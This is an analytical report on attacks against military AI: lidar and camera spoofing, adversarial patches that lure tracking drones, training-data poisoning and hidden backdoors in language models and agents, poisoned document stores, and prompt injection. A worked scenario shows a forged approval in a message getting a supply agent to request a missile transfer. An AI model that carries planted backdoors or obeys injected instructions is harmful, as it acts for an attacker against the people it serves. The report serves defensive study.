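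Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, attacked the lidar on a human-driven car travelling at 60 km/h on a straight, flat private road, using roadside equipment up to 110 metres away. At that speed, the attack made detection software miss a pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, about its braking distance. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 metres.

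For the false object, the team used an older lidar that scans in a predictable pattern. They inserted a wall that did not exist, made of about 1,000 points on average when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it. In a separate test, a vehicle controlled by driving software at up to 15 km/h stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there while the attack continued. When the team hid an inflatable car from the software, the vehicle drove into it at about 5 km/h.

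In these tests, a false sensor signal led to a physical action with no human decision in between. None of the tests combined high speed with automatic control, because the test site was too small. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses, which Sato and colleagues say defeats the method they used to create the false wall.

Some newer lidars also mark their pulses so that they can recognise their own reflections, a simple form of authentication. The team bypassed this too, and made a pedestrian disappear in every measurement at 60 km/h when the car was more than 40 metres away. At 20 to 30 metres, where braking mattered most, the attack succeeded half of the time. But the software missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack, so there is no evidence that the attack made a difference at that range.

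An attacker may be able to fool lidar without a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes using electromagnetic interference to add more than 16,000 false points to one commercial lidar's data, over five times as many as the best laser method. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that ordinary flat mirrors can add objects to a vehicle's picture of the road or remove them, although the researchers used a simulator to study the dangerous driving that resulted. A mirror emits no signal, so a defender could not find it by looking for a transmitter.

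Lidar results do not transfer directly to the air-defence battery at the port, which relies on radar. They apply more closely to uncrewed ground vehicles, some of which use the same kinds of sensor. Stopping is usually the safe response to doubt for such a vehicle, but an air-defence battery has no equally safe response. For vehicles, Sato and colleagues recommend slowing down when the sensor data look wrong.

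### A drone that misjudges distance

A signal can also mislead a machine about a real object. Some camera drones follow a chosen person by keeping the person's image the same size in the frame. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that made the tracking software lock on to a smaller area. The drone responded as if the person were moving away, and flew closer.

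The team tested three commercial drones without knowing their software, with ten flights each. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres, close enough to catch with a net gun, in 60 per cent of flights and within 6 metres in 30 per cent, but it never crashed. The two lighter models, which follow from only about 2 metres away, crashed in 60 and 80 per cent of flights. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones. When the team had full knowledge of the software, the best designs succeeded every time, but in those tests the experimenters carried the drone along the ground and imitated its response.

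This is perhaps the closest published experiment to using a crafted signal against a small autonomous weapon, since armed drones that follow targets by camera need some similar way to judge distance. Xie and colleagues point out that a person could also use the umbrella defensively, against a stalker's drone or an armed one.

### Deceiving several sensors at once

The RAND team expected sensor fusion to defeat most attacks, because a patch printed for a camera does not affect radar or a radio receiver. In 2022 they wrote that attacks were limited to one type of sensor, but a 2021 study of driverless cars had already hidden a 3D-printed object from a camera and a lidar at the same time. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) reports using only detectors' confidence scores to design single objects that mislead both camera detectors and detectors that combine camera and lidar data.

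Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted a false car or pedestrian into 400 recorded street scenes, at the same place in both the camera image and the lidar data so that the two would match. The software accepted the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5 per cent. The rate was 88 per cent for cars and 83 per cent for pedestrians.

The percentage is less alarming than it looks. The researchers edited the data on a computer and built no equipment, so they assumed that both physical deceptions had worked and lined up. A real attacker would have to match the two within a fraction of a second while the car moved. Every scene contained both false signals, so the experiment cannot show how much the second one helped. Many of the pedestrians also barely passed the software's confidence threshold of 0.5, and the median for those accepted was 0.56. A threshold of 0.6 would have rejected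 more than half of them, but also some real people.

Researchers have done little testing on real roads of whether an attacker can make a camera and a lidar both detect the same false object. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars and found that only a few examined sensor fusion and that real-world testing was limited.

An attacker may not have to deceive every sensor. *SoK* (2025), a separate survey, traces how an attack on lidar alone can lead to a collision when the fusion software gives lidar the most weight. The camera data is still correct but has too little weight to change the result. The number of sensors on a vehicle or weapon is therefore a poor guide to its protection unless one also knows how the software resolves conflicts between them.

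### The Uber crash

Sensor fusion can fail badly even without an attacker. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had lidar, radar and a camera. Zhang and colleagues used the official accident report to work out why these sensors had not prevented the crash.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it changed its label for her at least six times. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. As a result, it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path, even after it had labelled her correctly. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the collision.

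The RAND team thinks the system relied on whichever sensor had reported most recently instead of combining data from all of them. A majority vote would not have saved her either, because two of the three sensors failed to identify her correctly. A case that is unusual for one sensor can also be unusual for others. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the crash.

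The RAND team recommends the same principle for military systems. The software should keep a running model of nearby objects and check each new detection against it, whatever label the detection carries. At the port, this could expose a false echo that appeared from nowhere or moved in an impossible way. It would help less against an adversary who could maintain a consistent false track, because the software would build a convincing history for an object that did not exist.

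### Which defences have worked

Retraining has the clearest result, with the recovery from 32 to 56 per cent in the simulated radar test, but it works only after the defender has examples of the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix could take days or weeks and that the software update could then take hours. They also estimate that the time to notice an attack is highly variable. Analysts can label the record that false objects leave and train on it, but hidden objects may leave no record.

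A less demanding defense is to shrink and enlarge the image, run a model on each version and compare the results, because a patch that fools a model at one size will probably fail at another. The RAND team recommends this and their drone test makes it plausible, but they did not measure how well it works.

The study also tested two other defences. One kept spare models in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use, which meant dividing the training data among them. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored only 10 to 12 per cent under an uninformed attack, against 18 per cent for a single model trained on all of it. The other defence scrambled the pixels in a secret way, which made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent.

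Software that looks for patches and removes them has had mixed results. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found two such defences that worked when tested on 540 photographs of a printed patch. Another did well on digital images but tended to mistake people for patches. On a battlefield, that error could delete a civilian from the image.

Consistency checks are promising only when the attacker has not planned for them. One check that Xie and colleagues tested raises an alarm if the tracked object does not move like a person. It caught the original umbrella patterns 61 per cent of the time, but less than 3 per cent of the time when the team designed the patterns with the check in mind. A second check still raised an alarm for 52 per cent of the redesigned patterns, but it also did so for 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas, so its alarms were of little use to the operator.

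A check is harder to evade when it compares sensors that measure different physical quantities. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) showed that false lidar signals could make a moving robot misjudge its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) strengthened that attack, then compared the lidar's estimate with one from motion sensors inside the vehicle. The comparison detected the attack and reduced the position error. Light from outside cannot change what a gyroscope measures, but errors in the motion sensors grow over time, as they do in drones.

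DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded two programmes on these problems. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, produced shared tools for testing defences, including Armory, a virtual test bed, and APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches. Shared tests matter because a defence can look excellent against an attack that its inventor chose.

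SABER, which began in 2025, is meant to test complete systems in conditions closer to combat. DARPA's *SABER* describes a team of specialists who will attack ground and air vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years. The agency justifies the programme by saying that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". This position is more cautious than RAND's. The lack of demonstrations may mean that the attacks are impractical, or only that few people have tried them on real military equipment.

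SABER's test vehicles address some gaps in earlier work. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle carries colour cameras and lidar, and the drone carries colour and thermal cameras. The attackers must consider several sensors together, and DARPA will vary how much they know about the systems. In February 2026 the agency gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for part of the work, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). No success rates from SABER appear to be public yet, either for hiding objects or creating them.

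## Experiments on poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The attacks on cameras, lidar and speech software all targeted models trained on uncorrupted data. An adversary who can corrupt the training data may need a much simpler signal during the attack. If the port battery's recognition model had learned to label a particular harmless echo "cruise missile", the adversary would only have to produce that echo.

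### Where corrupted data gets in

Attackers can first interfere when developers collect training data. Developers gather images, recordings and text from their own sensors, archives, vendors and the public web, and outsiders can add material to some of these sources without breaking into a computer. People then label the examples, and a careless or disloyal labeller can mark a decoy as a missile launcher. To save money, many developers start from a supplier's pre-trained model, so they inherit whatever it learned. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all of these outside resources fully. Their report summarises TrojAI, a multi-year programme at IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

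Retraining after deployment gives the enemy more influence, because the enemy partly decides what the sensors record. The simulated radar model recovered after retraining on images with reflectors because the researchers had labelled those images correctly. If an army mistook a week of decoys for armed drones and retrained its model on the footage, the model would learn the same mistake. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, is a civilian parallel. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for INSS, uses it to illustrate how quickly interaction with users can change a model's behaviour.

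An adversary can also corrupt the documents a model consults to answer questions, without changing the model itself. Hershkovitz compares an AI system to a three-storey building of data, algorithms and applications, in which corrupted data on the ground floor can distort an assessment or recommendation at the top.

Poisoned training data can do three kinds of damage. Imagine a phone app that names garden birds from photographs. If a prankster shuffles thousands of labels in its training data, the app gets worse at naming every bird, which is called general degradation, and its makers will probably notice. If the prankster relabels only the robins as wrens, the result is a targeted error, which testers will catch only if they check robins. With a backdoor, the app names every bird correctly unless there is a yellow teapot in the picture, in which case it answers "flamingo", so it will get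 a perfect score on any test without teapot photographs.

### The 250-document study

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning the public sources behind large training sets was practical, and that an attacker could potentially alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Researchers at the time generally assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models looked safer because even that small share of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

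Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the larger ones were generally trained on more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise write normally.

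One hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The team judged success by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. One plausible reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on more of it does little to erase the planted response. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. In one test, where the planted behaviour was complying with harmful requests, increasing the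 clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant in a model, because any nonsense counts as success. It is more like jamming than spoofing, since the user can see that the output is useless. A military saboteur would usually want a model that works well but gives one plausible wrong answer in the right circumstances.

The backdoor would also have to survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable product, which Souly and colleagues did not test for the 250-document attack. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They also did not determine whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. The 250 documents are therefore an upper limit on what one simple behaviour needed in models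 of these sizes, and the result does not show how many examples would corrupt a radar classifier.

### Harder behaviours and later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that triggered a harmful action. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor remained after the clean training. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 and 13.1 per cent for the smaller agents. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

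The 92.7 per cent figure is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If all the requests were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would be enough to produce it. Hu and colleagues count 32 attempts because a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times. That is reasonable for a criminal who needs only one success among thousands of users, but an adversary who needs a particular battery to fail on a particular night has far fewer chances. With the other trigger, 32 attempts produced the command for only 10.5 per cent of requests.

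The attack also took far more poisoned documents: about 500,000, or 0.1 per cent of the text, which is 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish study. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 documents and used the weaker trigger, the agent issued the command for 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. The two studies differ in too many ways for the ratio to measure exactly how much harder the attack is, but it is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough to produce harmful actions. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that models did not learn a hidden harmful action in fine-tuning with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and that standard benchmarks did not detect the action when models did learn it.

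These experimenters put the poison directly into the training data, whereas an outsider has to get it past the developer's selection process. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment on a public web page would get through, using simulations to avoid contaminating real sites. An attempted comment had about a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the final training set. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. Placing 500,000 would take about 385 million attempts. The estimate relies on one publicly documented selection process, and leading AI companies may filter differently.

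Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1 per cent of the text was poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary instruction training reduced the effect more in this model, where the difference fell to 2.6 points, than in the smallest model, where it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

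This appears to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that backdoors survived better in larger models, but the two studies planted different behaviours. A general preference can affect many ordinary answers, so later training has many opportunities to change it. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, and clean training data may never include the trigger. If this explanation is right, routine retraining would protect a military model better against a general bias than against a hidden trigger. Neither team tested a model close to the size of today's leading systems.

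### Poisoned document stores

A poisoned document store can affect answers immediately, because the model reads documents from it each time it answers a question. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts for each question they targeted to collections of millions of texts, and the language models gave the attacker's answer about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers knew in advance which questions users would ask. An adversary would have to guess what a military staff would ask, although some questions, such as which aircraft an ally flies from a given base, are fairly predictable.

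Suppose the port battery's decision-support software looks up aircraft in a store of intelligence reports, and an adversary has added a false report that the enemy has captured the friendly transport. The software could cite this report on the officer's screen, and the officer could open it and find that it matches the software's claim. This check would show that the software had reported its source accurately, but not that the source was true. The false report misleads by serving as evidence about the aircraft, which is a separate problem from text that contains hidden instructions to the model.

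Hershkovitz points out that human analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets. An analyst who checks an AI system's answer against one of these sources may be reading the same page that misled the system. Once staff find a false report, they can delete it, but a model already trained on it may need retraining.

### What carries over to military systems

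Closed datasets give a military real protection. A stranger can't add material to a classified archive of radar recordings, and an armed force can vet the people who label it. Smaller datasets are also easier to inspect. In the 250-document study, someone who read 10,000 random documents from the largest training set would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one, assuming all the documents were of similar length. If 250 of 5,000 military images were poisoned, someone who looked at 100 random images would almost certainly see at least one poisoned image. The inspector would still have to recognise it as poisoned, which is hard if the image is genuine and only the label is wrong.

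However, few military systems rely entirely on closed data. Commercial language models are trained largely on public text, and moving them onto a secure network does not undo that training. According to Toh and Mullins, Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on classified US military networks. The US government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the company over limits on use, so the label is not evidence of poisoning.

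Poisoned data can also arrive through contractors and allies. An ally may share labelled images without knowing that one of its suppliers was careless. Captured footage is harder to handle. It may be the only close-up material on a new enemy vehicle, so analysts want it in the training set quickly, but the enemy may have staged it or left it to be found. A force that excludes all such material avoids this risk but has less information about the enemy to train its model on.

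A shared supplier can also make separate systems fail together. If three batteries around the port use copies of the same poisoned model, one trigger could produce three matching alarms that should count as only one piece of evidence. Hershkovitz warns that an adversary could leave a backdoor dormant until a crisis, when an officer would have the least time to check why the alarms match.

### Poisoning as a state strategy

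Some writers now treat data itself as a military target. Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy, which could also profoundly affect civilian uses of data.

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should secretly poison the data behind rivals' military AI. His case rests largely on cost, since corrupting data is relatively cheap while finding and repairing the damage is expensive. The work could begin in peacetime, and a rival that stopped trusting its targeting software might return to slower human decisions. Conti would run such operations as covert action, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. He would also use the principles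 of the law of war as a guide, even where they are not strictly binding.

Conti concedes several risks. Rivals could retaliate, and he considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military and related organisations use open, commercial and foreign-derived data. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington. Poisoning could also erode trust in AI worldwide. He still thinks national security justifies the operations, provided they have legal and ethical oversight.

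The argument is weakest in assuming that the attacker can control the effects. Conti suggests limiting triggers to clearly defined military situations, but an outsider usually cannot test the rival's finished model, and the rival may retrain it. The experiments on language models give little reason to expect such control, since the results varied greatly with the behaviour, the trigger and the size of the model. Conti himself weakens his claim that poisoning would "ensure misidentification", saying instead that it might make misidentification more likely.

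Conti also counts "misfires" among the effects that would reduce a rival's effectiveness. A misfire could be a missile fired at an airliner, or at a force that had no intention of fighting. Poisoning that makes a rival's classifier worse at recognising American vehicles may also make it worse at telling military vehicles from civilian ones. That would be hard to reconcile with the law-of-war principle of distinction, which he wants planners to follow. Poison in public data could also reach American, allied and civilian models. The case for poisoning is stronger for a closed system with a narrow purpose, such as one that only sorts reconnaissance images for later review, but closed systems are also the hardest to reach.

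There is little public evidence that states already poison military models. Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases of data poisoning, and none involves a military model. Two were essentially research demonstrations: the 2023 work on Wikipedia and image datasets, and a 2018 study of a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. In the Tay case, members of the public changed a chatbot's behaviour. The closest to a state operation is the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked group of websites whose content has reached Wikipedia and could enter language models through training or document searches. Conti cites no case of a state poisoning a military model either. As with cloned voices, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such poisoning has not happened.

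### Defences and their measured limits

Provenance records list where each piece of data came from, who changed it and which models were trained on it. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published the guidance *AI Data Security*. It recommends tracking provenance, using cryptographic checks to detect alterations, and digitally signing the original dataset and each later revision. It does not measure how much poisoned data these steps would stop.

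Signed datasets have the same limitation as signed messages. If a contractor mislabelled the decoys before signing, the signature protects the wrong labels too. Provenance records are perhaps more useful after a problem is discovered, because they let a military find every model trained on data from the bad source. Hershkovitz recommends assuming that some poisoning will happen and running exercises in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable AI outputs.

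Filters are meant to remove poisoned text before training. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, ordinary filters for language and quality let through only 5.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments that had survived text extraction. They also let through only 7.2 per cent of comparable pages with natural comments, so they rejected most pages of this kind and barely distinguished the poisoned ones from the rest. Rewriting the text with a model removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page over time.

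An imperfect filter can still defeat a small attack. Removing 60 per cent of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which were too few in the gibberish study, although an attacker who expected the filter could plant more. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that, in language models and an image classifier, a set of poisoned examples could create a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task, even if it created none by itself. A defender who checks documents one at a time or tests a suspicious batch in isolation could therefore wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

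The TrojAI programme concentrated on finding backdoors in finished models, whose training data the buyer often cannot see. One approach looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, which is fast but becomes much less effective as models grow. The other, trigger inversion, searches for an input change that would set off a backdoor. It did better on larger models but needs far more computing power. Reese and colleagues report that methods often did not transfer from one kind of AI to another, such as from images to language, without substantial extra work.

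On one set of language models in the programme's tests, the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. Every backdoor in that set worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the same detectors varied widely in performance, and the worst result was roughly at the level of guessing. An adversary might accept a less reliable backdoor if it was harder to find. In an earlier test on question-answering models, however, the detectors did almost as well on unreliable backdoors as on reliable ones.

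False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because models develop weaknesses that nobody planted. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a model may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An adversary can exploit such a shortcut like a backdoor, so it is worth fixing, but finding one does not prove sabotage. Reconstructed triggers can also be hard to interpret. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed image triggers from a list of eight options. For one of the better reconstruction methods, between 3 and 92 per cent chose correctly, depending on the trigger.

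According to Reese and colleagues, the problem of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved. Retraining and pruning can weaken a backdoor, but the defender cannot be sure that nothing is left. The programme did not cover speech models, agents or language models with more than about seven billion parameters, which leaves out much of what militaries are now adopting. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where models came from, input filters and continuous monitoring.

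Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's actions before they take effect, since this can work even if nobody knows the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that caught every harmful action in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. But all the harmful actions were the same command in different conversations, so the test does not show how well the monitor would catch other harmful actions.

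This kind of monitoring suits agents better than recognition software. A command that sends files to a stranger looks suspicious in itself, but the label "cruise missile" is a normal output for the port battery's classifier, whether it is right or wrong. To catch a false label, the officer would need evidence that did not depend on the poisoned model, such as a camera view to inspect directly.

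## Experiments on language models that receive forged instructions

An adversary can manipulate a trained model without corrupting its training data if the model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads. This attack, called prompt injection, is most dangerous against agents, because they can send requests and run commands as well as write answers.

### Instructions and data in one stream

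A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an agent that handles military supplies, the sequence might contain the developer's standing rules, an officer's request, a stock list and an incoming message. The model produces an answer or a command one token at a time, calculating a likely next token from everything before it. Developers put markers between the parts to show where each came from, and they train the model to give the rules and the officer's request priority over anything in the message. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only a learned tendency that the right wording can sometimes overcome.

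Well-designed database software keeps commands and data separate, so it stores a command typed into a "name" box as a name instead of running it. Nobody has yet built an equally reliable separation into a language model.

German pilots who heard forged orders in 1943 could compare two voices, but a language model receives a claim of authority only as text. Mail software may check a message's digital signature. Unless other software enforces the result, however, the model receives it only as more text, such as a note that the sender is verified, which an adversary can also write.

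Like the false reports in a poisoned document store, a forged approval contains a false claim, in this case that somebody with authority has agreed to something. The model treats that claim as permission to act.

### One message through a supply agent

Suppose the port's air-defence battery gets its spare missiles from a depot where an agent handles routine correspondence. The agent can read messages, plan deliveries and send requests to the transport system. Johansson and Riihonen (2025) judged in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* that language models would need connections to other tools to be useful in military logistics. An attacker who injects an instruction could use those connections to move real equipment.

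An adversary takes over a contractor's account and uses it to send a message about a late delivery of spare parts. The message passes the mail system's sender check because it comes from the contractor's account. Further down, it claims that the logistics chief has approved moving twelve of the battery's missiles to another base. An officer asks the agent to deal with the morning's messages.

If the model treats the claim as true, it adds the transfer to its plan and fills in a transfer request, copying the logistics chief's name from the message into the "approved by" box. The transport system receives a complete request from an authorised agent and assigns a truck. The official record now lists the logistics chief as the approving officer, although nobody has decided to move the missiles. The forged approval could also have entered through an attachment, a comment in the stock list or a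 summary by another agent. A summary might be worse, because it could leave out that the claim came from a contractor.

The best place to stop the transfer is the transport system, which is ordinary software and doesn't need to interpret prose. It could ignore the "approved by" box and check a separate register for an approval that covers twelve missiles, that destination and that date. If only the logistics chief can add entries, using a key that the agent cannot access, the agent cannot create one by writing text. Asking the model whether the approval looks genuine would be a weaker check, because the forged text could also influence its answer.

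### Measured success rates

Much of the evidence comes from public competitions. In one held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that instructions planted in outside data succeeded in 27.1 per cent of user sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for instructions typed directly to the agent. A session could include several attempts, and the success rate per attempt was 3.4 per cent across both methods, or about 62,000 successes.

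*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. An adversary writing to the depot would have to guess both the conversation and the action.

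Newer models resist those attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from that competition work less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and revise the planted text after each failure. They tested it in 100 invented scenarios. In one, the attacker had to trick an agent booking a tutoring session into recording someone's blood pressure.

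Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, followed the planted instruction in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, each followed it in 99 scenarios within 320 attempts.

The planted actions were deliberately harmless, so the test measured whether a model obeys an outsider, not whether it recognises danger. A model might refuse an obviously destructive command more often, but that would not help much at the depot, where missile transfers are routine. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences Google runs outside the model. They left those defences on in a different test, which used an older Gemini model and a weaker attacker. The attacks in that test succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

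The attacker's success depended heavily on which model it ran on. The results against Gemini 4 Argon came from an attacker that also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. With older Gemini models, the attacker almost never succeeded within 150 attempts, and with Kimi K3 it succeeded in about 3 per cent of scenarios. An adversary limited to downloadable models such as Kimi K3 would therefore have found the strongest target hard to attack in late 2026, but such attacks will become easier as those models improve.

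In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with injections, most of which they had found on real websites. They tried each one unchanged against web-browsing agents, then let an automated attacker revise it, with up to 64 attempts per task. The table shows success rates over 1,024 tasks for four of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts | Attacks aimed at the answer | Attacks aimed at an action |
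|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The last two columns divide the revised attacks by goal. Corrupting what an agent told its user was easier than making it change something, such as a file or a message, and the difference was large for the two most resistant models. Military users may therefore face more risk from a misleading answer than from an unauthorised action. A person still has to act on a misleading answer, but there is no suspicious command for a monitor to catch.

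Developers' results also vary with the kind of task. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

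Newer models are not always more resistant. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Anthropic had disclosed this, though the researchers thought it had done so quietly and under a reassuring headline.

### From one attempt to many

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the lowest success rate in the second competition, 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one success would be 39 per cent in 100 attempts and 92 per cent in 500.

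The assumption that attempts succeed independently was nearly right for one small model (1.5 billion parameters). *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that the most effective type of attack worked about half the time, which gave an estimated 86 per cent chance of success within three attempts and 99.6 per cent within ten. Resending one fixed prompt was somewhat less effective, at 94 per cent within ten.

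For stronger models, the formula can overstate the danger. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 17.8 per cent per attempt would give an attacker a more than 99 per cent chance of success against Opus 4.6 within 25 attempts, but Anthropic measured 78.6 per cent after 200. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated failure on one scenario suggests that further attempts will fail too. The second competition showed the same pattern, with participants making about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 but succeeding in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

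Sending five hundred or so messages to one depot would probably attract attention, so an adversary would be safer practising in private on a commercial model. Dziemian and colleagues found that some of what an attacker learns this way carries over to other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker downloadable model, worked on Opus 4.5. Practising against a strong model is therefore much more useful, but the adversary still wouldn't know the depot agent's rules and tools, and might never learn why an attempt had failed.

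### What armed forces have fielded

The US military had put language models into everyday use by late 2026. An official said that GenAI.mil, its main portal for them, had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million people were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

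The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. A critical commentary, *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), notes that ChatGPT and Grok may both handle "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts even though it is not secret. A GenAI.mil task force has been streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*.

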